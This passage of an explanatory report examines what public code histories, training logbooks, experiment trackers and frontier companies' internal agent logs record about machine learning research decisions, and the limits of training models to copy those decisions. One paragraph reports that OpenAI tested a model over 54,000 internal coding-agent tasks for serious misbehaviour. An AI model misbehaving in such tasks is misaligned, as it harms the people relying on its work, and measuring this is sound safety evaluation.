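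At 80% accuracy, a notebook with 20 versions would have about four wrong labels among its 19 edits. These errors hardly matter when the labels are averaged over thousands of notebooks, which is mostly how Yan and colleagues use them, but they matter more for training a model on the individual steps.

Agreement on the labels also does not make them correct. The people who checked them inferred the purpose from the code, as the models had, and nobody asked the entrants. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the labels are not observations of what a developer was thinking.

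Gong and colleagues report no human check of the decisions in ResearchTrails or their outcome labels. They did test how well GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 score the closeness of a predicted decision to the real one, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol described the real decisions correctly. The matching of quotations rules out invented code, but GPT-5.6 Sol could still have misread real code.

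One concern is that the usable repositories from 2022 to 2024 yielded 12 to 14 decisions per 100 stored commits, while those from 2025 yielded about five. Gong and colleagues don't explain the drop. Researchers may have started to commit their work in smaller pieces, perhaps because AI tools now write much of the code. The language model may also have grouped the commits more coarsely. Having people check a few dozen trajectories from each year would help distinguish between these explanations.

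### Missing from both datasets

The six fields that Air Street Press proposed for a decision record make it easier to see what a code history can supply.

| Field | ResearchTrails | TraceML, human part |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence available at the time | Earlier decisions, without their results | Earlier code, with a score for under half of the versions |
| Options considered | Only those that somebody coded | Only those that somebody coded |
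| Expected result, confidence and cost | None | None |
| Choice and reason | The choice | The choice, and a model's guess at its purpose |
| Outcome | Whether the code survived | Whether the leaderboard score improved, where there is one |
| Revised belief | None | None |

Some of these gaps come from how the two groups processed the data, and other researchers could narrow them. Both pipelines delete notebook outputs, which Yan and colleagues did partly to protect privacy. Those outputs often include the numbers a researcher was looking at when deciding what to do next. Where the outputs are still public, a later version of either dataset could restore some of them.

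Other gaps are permanent. ResearchTrails follows a repository's main branch and the branches that researchers merged into it. It misses experiments on unmerged branches and those that researchers ran and deleted before the next commit. Kaggle entrants also run private experiments on their own computers, and some later publish a cleaned-up version. Both datasets omit options that were only discussed, so neither reduces the selective labels problem.

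The invented filtering project could be recovered fairly well if its two researchers had committed their code every day. The history would contain the sorting script, the three further measures of difficulty, and the filter that replaced them. It would probably also include the repair of the faulty script, though a labeller might dismiss that as routine. But the project changed direction in month four because one researcher read the documents, and neither dataset would have recorded that because reading doesn't change any code.

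## Which other public records exist, and do they add up to a usable amount?

A diary could have recorded why the filtering project changed direction, which its code history does not show. The researcher who read the documents might have written that afternoon, "the hardest files are mostly garbled, try deleting them." A few teams have published such diaries. Other public sources contain scores, crashed runs or criticism that papers and code histories leave out.

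### Logbooks of large training runs

Training a very large language model takes weeks on hundreds of machines. Things break at all hours, so the engineers on call write down what happened for the next shift. In 2022 Meta released the logbook for OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* describes the logbook as part of a release of all the company's notes on the model's development. The logbook is 114 pages long, according to Glenn Lockwood's web page *OPT-175B* and a course forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*. Lockwood dates the run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022.

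*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. When the loss (the model's error during training) shot up and did not come back down, the team returned to an earlier saved copy of the model and continued with a lower learning rate. They learned to choose the copy by checking two internal measurements that tended to go wrong along with the loss. They also tried replacing AdamW, the algorithm that updated the model, with a simpler one called SGD, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

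The switch to SGD is a negative result that most papers would omit. But the record is narrow, because Zhang and colleagues had already settled many of the interesting questions before the run began by taking most of the model's design from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, partly to reduce the risk of instability. Lockwood estimates that the job ran for only 52% to 59% of those two months. A model trained on the logbook would learn much more about rescuing a failing run than about choosing what to study.

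BLOOM, a model of similar size, came from BigScience, an open research workshop. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the main run lasted about three and a half months, from March to July 2022. BigScience published the raw log during training and updated it every hour, according to its project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Its engineers also wrote "chronicles" of the main run and of earlier practice runs. In one practice experiment, they halved the learning rate, which seemed to help. Then the loss jumped at step 11,500 and took about 2,000 steps to recover, and they put the experiment on hold to try other things. They could leave open whether the idea had worked, which they couldn't have done in a paper.

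Few such logbooks exist. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public logbooks for large models, has six entries from 2021 to 2023. Two belong to BigScience, and one is a section of an ordinary paper. Even if the list omits twice as many logbooks as it includes, the total would be only 18.

Some teams now publish long guides to their projects. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says that published reports show only what worked, with some "rosy retrospection", and that it will also cover the late-night debugging. Such a guide is more candid than a paper, but the team still chooses which mistakes to describe after it knows how the project ended.

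### The "deeper spoonbill" experiment

Marin, a project that develops language models in public, comes closer to a running record of research. It links many of its experiments to a GitHub discussion page and a report with charts from the runs.

*916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* describes an 8-billion-parameter model near the end of training. The team wanted to know whether lowering the learning rate further would help when they later fine-tuned the model on example answers, but the loss began to rise. They tried adding z-loss in the last stretch of training to "see if that helps". Z-loss is a small penalty that discourages the model from producing extremely large scores for possible next words. It seemed to prevent the rise in a quick test, so they repeated the longer run with the penalty, and that fixed the problem.

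The team also compared the runs layer by layer. In the run without the penalty, the gradient (the signal that determines how training changes each parameter) exploded in the model's last layer. This happened only once the learning rate was low, and well before the loss rose. Someone watching only the loss would have looked for the cause in the wrong part of the run.

A code history of this episode might show that a developer turned on z-loss. It would leave out the rising loss, the test and the diagnosis, which could teach a model when to try the same thing. The report has most of what a decision record needs, although "see if that helps" is a weak statement of what the team expected.

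Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists about three dozen experiments, 16 of them with a one-line conclusion. Five of the 16 conclusions are negative: reformatted text brought no major improvement to the final phase of training in three experiments, a mixture of formats made no major difference, and a method for transferring settings between model sizes was "not worth it". McGreivy and Hakim, by contrast, found no abstract that reported only bad results. The list also describes one promising result as a "loose end" that the team should pursue further, a rare public record of an option that researchers had considered but not yet taken.

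Some of the reasons in these reports were written down after the fact. Marin's account of a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, explains why the team at first tolerated sudden spikes in the loss. The model recovered quickly each time, other practitioners had told the team that such spikes were fine, and the model was far ahead of their test models for the computing it had used. The team still tried several fixes, including stricter limits on the size of each update, before changing the model's architecture. The explanation is believable and more detailed than anything in a typical paper, but it is in the past tense, so the team may have tidied it in hindsight.

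### Crashed runs and record times

Many researchers use an experiment tracker, a service that automatically saves the settings, scores and code version of every run. Some leave the pages for their runs public. One page, HomebrewNLP's *high-lr* (2022), gives the exact command, code version and machine type for a run that crashed after 67 minutes. The notes field is empty. Judging by its name, the run was presumably a test of a high learning rate, but "crashed" could mean that the training became unstable, the machine failed, or somebody closed the program.

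A sentence or two can explain the decisions behind a training run. On the tracker page for *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, a language model with openly published training data, the developers note that the loss spiked repeatedly and that they let the run continue because it always recovered. They say they now blame an unlucky random starting point. The note records a choice, the reason for it and a revised belief, and it probably took a minute to write.

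Experiment trackers can supply a lot of numerical data. The dataset *rig training logs* covers 342 runs in twelve studies and records the loss at every step and measurements for each layer. Most of the studies vary the learning rate, the amount of text per step or the random starting point. A model could learn from these logs what a healthy run looks like. It could also learn how much runs with the same settings differ by chance, which is part of knowing when to trust a result, but it could not learn why the researchers chose those studies.

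The same is true on a larger scale of OpenML, a website where people share datasets and the results of running algorithms on them. It holds millions of runs, including many bad ones, in a standard format with their settings and scores. But a large share of the runs came from scripts that tried one setting after another, so often the only decision to record was the decision to run the script.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight graphics processors. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports that contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three between June 2024 and May 2025, through 21 successive records. Each record comes with its training script, its time, a public announcement and a summary of the changes, so it is easy to see how much time each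 improvement saved. One record came entirely from upgrading a software library.

The speedrun has better scores than ResearchTrails and a more research-like goal than most Kaggle contests, and contestants have invented methods that later helped much larger models. But only successful attempts become records, so the attempts that made training slower are mostly missing. The 21 records also give only 20 steps from one to the next.

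### Reviews, rejected papers and recordings

Conference reviews contain reasons for judging research good or bad, which the other sources mostly lack. Some conferences publish the reviews, the authors' replies and the final decisions on the website OpenReview. ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, also publishes them for rejected papers, which adds thousands of projects a year.

Records of rejected papers would only partly correct the bias in ResearchTrails towards accepted papers, because researchers still thought the rejected work was worth submitting, and many rejected papers are accepted elsewhere later. Projects that researchers abandoned early, before submitting a paper, do not appear in either group.

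Reviewers also judge the finished paper, so most of their comments concern its claims and evidence, not what to do next. The authors' replies are more useful as records of the research process. For example, a reviewer might suspect that a method beats its rival only because the authors tuned it more carefully, and the authors might respond by tuning the rival and reporting the new score. This exchange contains a doubt, an experiment chosen to resolve it and the result, all with dates. However, the authors want the paper accepted, so they may not mention an experiment that weakened their case.

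Recordings of researchers at work are probably the most complete records of their reasoning. Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks function internally, has posted videos in which he works on small research problems while thinking aloud. Viewers can hear him consider an option and drop it before he writes any code, which no repository would show. Few such recordings exist, each session lasts hours rather than months, and a researcher who knows people are watching may choose a tidier problem. Somebody would also have to infer his actions from the screen, as an earlier project did with videos of the game *Minecraft*. ScholaWrite, a dataset that Gong and colleagues mention, is also detailed, but it records only authors' edits to their manuscripts.

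### Permission to train on them

Developers may need permission to train on records that anyone can read. Meta's repository is mostly under the MIT licence, as is the main speedrun repository, and Marin uses Apache 2.0. Both licences allow almost any use, including commercial use, as long as anyone who redistributes the material keeps the legal notices. Ecosyste.ms lists the licence of BigScience's repository only as "other", so a developer would have to read the terms. Tracker pages, reviews and videos are harder to use because many have no clear licence, or one that depends on the website or conference. Courts in several countries are still deciding when developers may train on copyrighted material without permission.

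Licence restrictions removed few repositories from ResearchTrails. Gong and colleagues exclude repositories whose licence restricts research use, as well as known repositories that several papers share. Subtracting their other exclusions from the totals shows that these two rules together removed only 16 of the 693 repositories that had passed the other tests. A company building a commercial product might need a stricter rule and lose many more, because programmers who publish code without a licence keep all rights to it by default.

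### Thirty million positions or a thousand problems

Whether all this adds up to a usable amount depends on what the model already knows.

Early successes of imitation learning used enormous collections of recorded games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in 160,000 games, as Silver and colleagues (2016) report in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. Vinyals and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used 971,000 recorded games to train AlphaStar, which played the video game *StarCraft II*. ResearchTrails, with 599 trajectories and 13,271 decisions, looks far too small by comparison. Even though the rules of Go fit on a page, AlphaGo had over 2,000 times as many positions as ResearchTrails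 has decisions.

Two results suggest the reverse. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, improved a language model's performance on competition mathematics by training it on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning, selected from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on the whole pool was hardly better. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, got a similar result with 817 examples. By this standard, ResearchTrails already has more than enough decisions.

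The two comparisons lead to different conclusions because the models started with different amounts of knowledge. AlphaGo's network began with random numbers and had to learn everything about Go from the games, including which groups of stones were in danger. The models in *s1* and *LIMO* had already been trained on trillions of words, including a lot of mathematics. They could do most of the individual steps, so the examples mainly taught them to reason at length and check their work before answering. A thousand examples can be enough for that, but they can't teach a model a skill it lacks.

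Whether the public records are enough depends on how much research judgment a language model picks up before it is trained on any research trajectories. It has read papers, code, textbooks and forum arguments about failed runs, and the rapid rise in experimental taste that Jaffe and Sherburn measured suggests that current models have some judgment, whatever its source. Other parts of the skill, such as knowing when to give up on a project after four months, may barely appear in that text. For those parts, research is closer to AlphaGo's situation, and the public records are far too small.

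Even the optimistic comparison requires somebody to pick a thousand good examples. In mathematics, a curator can check the final answer against a known solution, but no such check exists for a decision to drop an idea, and the outcome labels in ResearchTrails don't show which choices were wise. The logbooks, Marin's reports and the better tracker notes give a curator more evidence, because they often include a reason and a result. Together they would probably yield hundreds of good decision records, most of them about keeping large training runs stable.

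The usable amount also depends on what counts as one example. Silver and colleagues trained a network on complete human games of Go to predict the winner from a position, but it memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so 200 of them are worth much less than 200 positions from different games. Decisions in a research project vary more than moves in Go, but they also share a topic, a team and an outcome. All 13,271 decisions might be useful for training a model to design the next experiment, but a model trained to predict which projects succeed would have at most 599 examples, all from successful projects.

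A much smaller collection would be enough for testing. If a model is tested on predicting the researcher's choice in 500 independent decisions, the margin of error on its accuracy is about four percentage points.

### How much could a year of new papers add?

Code histories are the only source here that grows steadily without anyone keeping a diary, and their growth can be estimated from the number of new papers. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), who introduced Scientist World in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, found 124,816 papers in the main AI categories of the preprint server arXiv over fourteen months, or roughly 9,000 a month. If 4% of them yielded a trajectory, as in ResearchTrails, a year of papers would give about 4,300 trajectories (9,000 × 12 × 0.04), or about 96,000 decisions at an average of 22.2 per trajectory.

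This is arithmetic, not a measurement, and reasonable changes to the assumptions move it a long way:

| Assumption | Trajectories a year | Decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average for NeurIPS papers from 2022 to 2025 | 4,300 | 96,000 |
| NeurIPS papers from 2025 only | 3,900 | 56,000 |
| Average for NeurIPS papers that have an arXiv preprint | 5,300 | 118,000 |
| NeurIPS average, applied only to the papers that pass the Scientist World filters | 720 | 16,000 |

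The second row is lower mainly because the 2025 trajectories are shorter, averaging 14 or 15 decisions, compared with 26 in 2024. The third is higher because a fifth of the NeurIPS papers had no arXiv identifier in the index that Gong and colleagues used, and papers taken from arXiv cannot be lost this way. The last row uses the 1,500 or so papers a month that Lu and colleagues consider good enough, suitable in type and cheap enough to reproduce. That figure is a cautious guess at how many papers resemble NeurIPS papers, though the cost of reproducing a paper has little to do with whether its team kept its code history.

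There are other reasons to doubt that the NeurIPS yield would carry over to the wider pool. Gong and colleagues chose the conference for its broad range of topics and because many of its papers have arXiv links, which makes it convenient to search but not typical. NeurIPS also encourages authors to share code. The wider pool includes surveys, opinion pieces, theory and company reports, many of which have no repository. But it also includes projects that no conference accepted, and these would be more valuable per trajectory than another few hundred successes.

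Even at 96,000 decisions a year, matching AlphaGo's 30 million positions would take about three centuries. Matching the thousand examples in *s1* would take four days, but the decisions would come without reasons or results. The recorded decisions may also become less human, because researchers increasingly let AI tools write and commit their code. A commit history from 2026 may show what a tool tried after a single instruction, with the researcher's own choice visible only in what was kept.

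## What do frontier AI companies record about their own research?

When an AI tool writes a commit, the public repository contains the code but not the instruction behind it. The researcher's employer may well have both. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code, run commands and start experiments, and the researcher directs it by typing. A session can therefore leave an agent trace that includes the researcher's request, the agent's edits, the output of each run, and any message in which the researcher told the agent that its approach was wrong, all without the researcher having to keep separate notes.

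Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, now do much of their research this way. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on this in 2026. The figures are self-reported, and both companies have a reason to report heavy use because they sell the agents.

### From office hours to agent sessions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total working time was lower than humans'.

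eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. But an hour of agent time can leave a record whether or not the work was good.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the latest model had roughly quadrupled their output, which Anthropic suspects is also too high.

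The companies' measurements also have gaps. Anthropic's system for identifying code written by Claude misses some of it. OpenAI's data covers most but not all agent use, and its "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Even with a generous allowance for these problems, a large part of the daily work at both companies now passes through software that can record it.

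Some of that work used to happen in conversation. OpenAI reports that several teams held office hours for researchers who were having trouble with their experiments, that attendance fell in 2026, and that one team has stopped holding them. One Anthropic employee recalls asking colleagues "Can you help me get this script running?" and regrets that such requests now go to Claude. This shift helps anyone collecting research-process data, because a question typed to an agent can be saved with the answer and whatever happened next.

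### Which parts of research reach the agents

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The scheme divides AI research and development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Every category of work grew between January and August 2026, including technical help, the monitoring of runs, and code for research and infrastructure, which was the largest category in January. High-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of the output.

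OpenAI measured output in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, which makes planning look smaller than it is. An instruction to drop an idea may take ten tokens, while the code for the next idea takes ten thousand, so a tiny share of the tokens could still contain many decisions. But the low figure also fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The logs probably contain much more about how to carry out an experiment than about why it was worth running.

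Researchers' judgment does appear in the record when they intervene in an agent's work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Each time, somebody looked at the agent's work and wanted something different, so these corrections are obvious candidates for training data. However, OpenAI's figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In research, the omitted tasks may include many of the interesting ones, such as a sound experiment that found nothing.

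Corrections may also become rarer. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. On the most open-ended tasks, a Claude model acting as judge rated 76% of sessions in May 2026 as successful without correction, up 50 percentage points in six months. If researchers start more sessions but intervene in fewer of them, most of the new data in the logs will record the agents' own choices.

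### Anthropic's 129 detours

Anthropic has used its logs to test whether a model can choose the next step in an investigation better than a researcher did. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored badly on a standard test. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher chose a direction that temporarily led the work astray, for a total of 129 moments.

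In an invented example, a training run crashes every night. The researcher suspects a new batch of data and spends two hours inspecting it, then discovers that a disk was full. The test would cut the log just before she turns to the data. A model would read the log up to that point and propose a next step. A separate Claude model, which can see how the session ended, would then judge whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

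Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Each figure is based on 129 moments and has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The improvement comes to about 17 moments, somewhat more than chance would usually produce.

Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. Suppose two researchers each choose well 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If we look only at the first researcher's mistakes, the second will have chosen better in 70% of them, though the two are equally good. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. It uses the human choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models, which is fair.

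According to a footnote, Anthropic checked the judge for bias by running the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A judge that always favoured AI suggestions would have favoured them here too, so the result rules out that bias, though not a milder one. This time the selection works against the models, since strong moves are hard to improve on.

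The two results can be combined into a rough estimate of how often the model would beat the researcher overall, assuming that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview and that every choice a researcher makes belongs to one of the two groups. If a quarter of the choices were detours, the model would beat the researcher about 31% of the time (0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20%). To reach 50%, detours would have to make up more than two-thirds of the choices, which seems unlikely at a company with productive research. Anthropic doesn't estimate the real share.

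Hindsight is also a problem, because the judge could see the result of the researcher's choice but not of the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out. This is the selective labels problem again. In the invented session, checking the new data first may have been sensible, since new data is a common cause of trouble, but a judge that can see the disk was full will probably mark it down. If a company used the same kind of judge to supply rewards in training, those rewards would have the same flaw.

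The 256 moments still improve on code histories as research-process data because they include what the researcher had seen in the session before making each choice, such as error messages and test scores. ResearchTrails lacks this information.

### Old bugs as exam questions

OpenAI also builds tests from its own past problems. The system card for GPT-5.4 (a system card is a company's published account of a model's testing and safety) describes OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 problems from the company's research and engineering. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day, and some had affected the outcome of large training runs. The model gets the code and the files the runs produced, and has to explain what went wrong. A typical problem might be an unexpected drop in performance or a subtle mistake in the code. The best score was 8.33%, or fewer than two of the 20 problems.

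OpenAI has since dropped the test. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a review found that models could not have solved some of the problems under the test's conditions, which made the overall results hard to interpret. Records of real problems can have this weakness even when the team kept the code and logs. The team may have found the cause by looking at a machine or asking the colleague who set it up, which a model with only the files can't do.

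The replacement uses 41 real bugs from internal research experiments, which experienced researchers had taken hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of 41. OpenAI considers debugging a key research skill because bugs waste compute and delay the test of an idea. Debugging is also one of the easiest research skills to test from records, because somebody eventually found the fault, so a grader can compare the model's answer with it.

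OpenAI has used its ordinary logs for testing on a much larger scale, though its purpose was to measure how often a model misbehaved. It ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra got roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. The number of tasks gives some idea of how much the company keeps. If each task contained a single recorded choice by a researcher, the sample would be four times the size of ResearchTrails. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the tasks involved research, and many were presumably routine programming.

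### Do the companies train on these logs?

Very little is public about what frontier AI companies record about their own research. Anthropic describes using its sessions to test models and measure how its staff work, but doesn't mention training on them. OpenAI describes Astra's training data in a single sentence, stating that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

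OpenAI gave slightly more detail about the data for two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, quotes OpenAI's description in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*. One source was information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That could include logs of research sessions, but it could equally mean that researchers wrote practice questions. The centre scored OpenAI's disclosure of how it acquires data at zero.

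OpenAI says that some of the examples it used to train Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests came from production, meaning from people using its products. So the company has a way to turn logs into training data, but this doesn't show that it trains on records of its own research.

OpenAI might be expected to train on its own research records, because it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and thousands of recorded corrections by its staff look like suitable material. But a model trained on a company's research logs might reveal unpublished methods to customers, so the company might have to keep it for internal use. The company would also need to keep any records it uses as tests out of training, because otherwise a good score would only show that the model had memorized the answers.

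### Finished work from contractors

Companies also pay for records of other people's work. In January 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, which supplies training data, had asked contractors to upload real work from their past and current jobs. According to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, which relays the report, OpenAI wanted the actual document, spreadsheet, presentation, image or code repository, not a summary. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* adds that contractors had to pair each file with the original request, such as a manager's instruction, and that OpenAI preferred complex work that had taken a long time. The files were meant for both training and evaluating models.

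A request and a finished file show only the start and end of a project. In the invented filtering project, the request would have been to find out whether sorting documents helps, and the finished file would have been a paper about filtering them. A reader with both could tell that the plan had changed, which the paper alone doesn't reveal, but not when or why. A repository with its full commit history would add some of the missing steps. Nothing in the accounts of the report suggests that OpenAI was looking for machine learning research in particular.

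### Meta's recordings of computer use

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that software on their computers would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots to train AI models, according to Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees' Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. A spokesman said Meta would not use data from the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, to assess employees' performance.

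Jacobs reports in *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history* that Meta's recording software covered more than 200 apps and websites and captured the contents of emails and messages. Some employees concluded that it also logged code changes, browsing history and whatever they copied and pasted. Meta called these claims "fundamentally inaccurate" without addressing the details.

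The recordings, however, were meant to teach AI models basic computer use rather than research. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026) quotes the internal announcement, which described the models as already excellent at research and at technical skills like coding, but lacking basic skills such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A recording of clicks demonstrates those basic skills completely, but it would leave out most of the thinking involved in research. It might well show a researcher reading documents, though, which code histories miss entirely.

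The programme lasted about two months. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against it, and in June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that the collected data, including private conversations, was open to people across the company. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported the programme's suspension on 22 June. Meta has not permanently cancelled the programme and says participation would be optional if it returned.

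It is unclear whether any model was trained on the recordings. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, relaying *Business Insider*, reports that a Meta manager said in July that the company had not used them to train its latest models. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the same month that the data had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if Meta used the data for tests or experimental models, but the company has not explained how they fit together.

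### Privacy, secrecy and the conversation over lunch

Many countries limit this kind of recording by law. TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees' keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents* notes that American companies generally have to do little more than inform their staff. Artvoice reports that German courts, by contrast, allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime, and that Italy bans electronic monitoring of productivity. Valerio De Stefano, a labour law professor cited by Artvoice, thinks the European Union's data protection rules would probably forbid a programme like Meta's. Keeping the software on American computers didn't fully solve the problem. Jacobs reports that Meta told staff the software would capture a chat between an American employee and a colleague abroad.

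Agent logs raise fewer of these problems because researchers know they are typing into a company tool, but the logs can still contain a colleague's name, a password or a customer's data.

The work that contractors upload often belongs to a former employer. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing". Liberal.gr, citing the *Wired* report, quotes the intellectual property lawyer Evan Brown as saying that a laboratory taking this approach exposes itself to great risk because it relies on contractors to decide what is confidential. A machine learning researcher's former employer may want to keep the record of what failed confidential.

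Outsiders are unlikely to see the internal logs. OpenAI promises to keep publishing measurements of its research, but says it must balance this against protecting security and proprietary information. So far, both companies have released percentages and charts but no session logs.

Even someone with full access would find gaps in the records. The table shows what two kinds of recording would have preserved if the researchers in the filtering project had been working with an agent when they gave up on sorting.

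| What happens | Agent's log | Recording of the screen |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher asks the agent to compare the measures of difficulty | The request and the scores | The same |
| Over lunch, she and her colleague agree that six repeat runs cost too much | Nothing | Nothing |
| She tells the agent to cancel the repeats | The instruction, and the reason if she types it | The same |
| She opens the "hardest" documents and reads them | Nothing, unless the agent opens them for her | Pictures of the documents |
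| She realises that quality may matter more than order | Nothing | Nothing |
| She asks the agent to delete the garbled files | The request and the new code | The same |

The rows for the decision and the idea are empty, so a model trained on either recording would have to infer both from the instructions that came afterwards. It might infer them correctly here, because the reason for deleting garbled text is easy to guess. "Cancel the repeats" is harder to interpret, since the researchers might have lost faith in the measure, run out of money or needed the machines for something else.

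This matters because researchers can exercise judgment without typing anything, and Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage over AI in research judgment.

Sessions are also short compared with projects. Anthropic could identify detours because the work in each session got back on track before the session ended, so the log contained both the mistake and the evidence that it was a mistake. A researcher who spends four months on the wrong question leaves hundreds of sessions, each of which may look like a success. To find the mistake, somebody would have to link those sessions to each other and to a much later result, which might be in a colleague's logs.

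## What can a model learn by copying recorded decisions, and where does copying fail?

If a company linked its sessions into complete projects, it could train a model to copy its researchers. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains the model to predict what a researcher did next from everything recorded up to that decision. This method has several well-studied weaknesses, and most of them would remain even with ten times as many records of the same kind.

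### The cloning objective

Behaviour cloning searches for the parameters θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log π_θ(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

Here n is the number of recorded projects, i stands for one project and t for one decision in it. The researcher's action is aᵢₜ, and the history hᵢₜ is everything recorded up to that point. The policy π_θ is the model treated as a rule for acting, and π_θ(a | h) is the probability it assigns to action a after history h. The logarithm of that probability is close to zero when the model assigns the researcher's action a probability near one, and strongly negative when the probability is very low. The two sums run over every decision in every project, and the minus sign turns the total into a penalty.

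In month three of the invented filtering project, the researchers chose to look at the data rather than repeat a promising measure of difficulty or try a new one. If the model gave that choice a probability of 0.2, its penalty is 1.61, which falls to 0.51 if training raises the probability to 0.6.

The formula has no term for the outcome. The penalty would be the same if reading the documents had not helped, and the formula doesn't reward the model for giving a higher probability to a better option than the one the researchers took.

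Copying should work best for decisions that come up often and whose reasons are in the recorded history. The OPT-175B logbook, for example, records both the jumps in the loss and how the engineers responded, so a few dozen such episodes could teach a language model how to respond. The model could probably also learn to run small experiments before large ones, and to suspect a bug when a gain looks too good.

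### Small errors over a hundred decisions

A model trained to copy researchers' decisions will make mistakes, and each mistake changes the situation it faces next. In the filtering project, the model might miss the bug in month two and spend month three tuning a sorting method that does nothing. By month four, it would be in a situation the researchers never faced, so it would have no recorded example of how to recover.

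Suppose the model gets 1% of its decisions wrong, at random. The chance that it makes 100 decisions without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The damage from a mistake depends on whether the model can recover. The table shows the two extremes for projects of three lengths, including the median (15 decisions) and the longest (205 decisions) in ResearchTrails.

| Decisions | Chance of no mistake | Expected bad decisions, if it recovers at once | Expected bad decisions, if it never recovers |
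|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 86% | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 205 | 13% | 2 | 119 |

In the last column, a project about 14 times as long has about 100 times as many bad decisions. (An error rate of 1% is generous for research, where two good researchers often disagree about the next step. On the other hand, many of those disagreements do no harm.)

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general result. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the copy's error rate in the situations the expert gets into. If J stands for the expected total cost, then

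J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

A copy with error rate ε makes about Tε mistakes over T decisions, and each can spoil up to T steps, which gives the bound of T²ε. With 100 decisions and a 1% error rate, T²ε is 100, the highest cost the project could have, so the bound is uninformative. This is a worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

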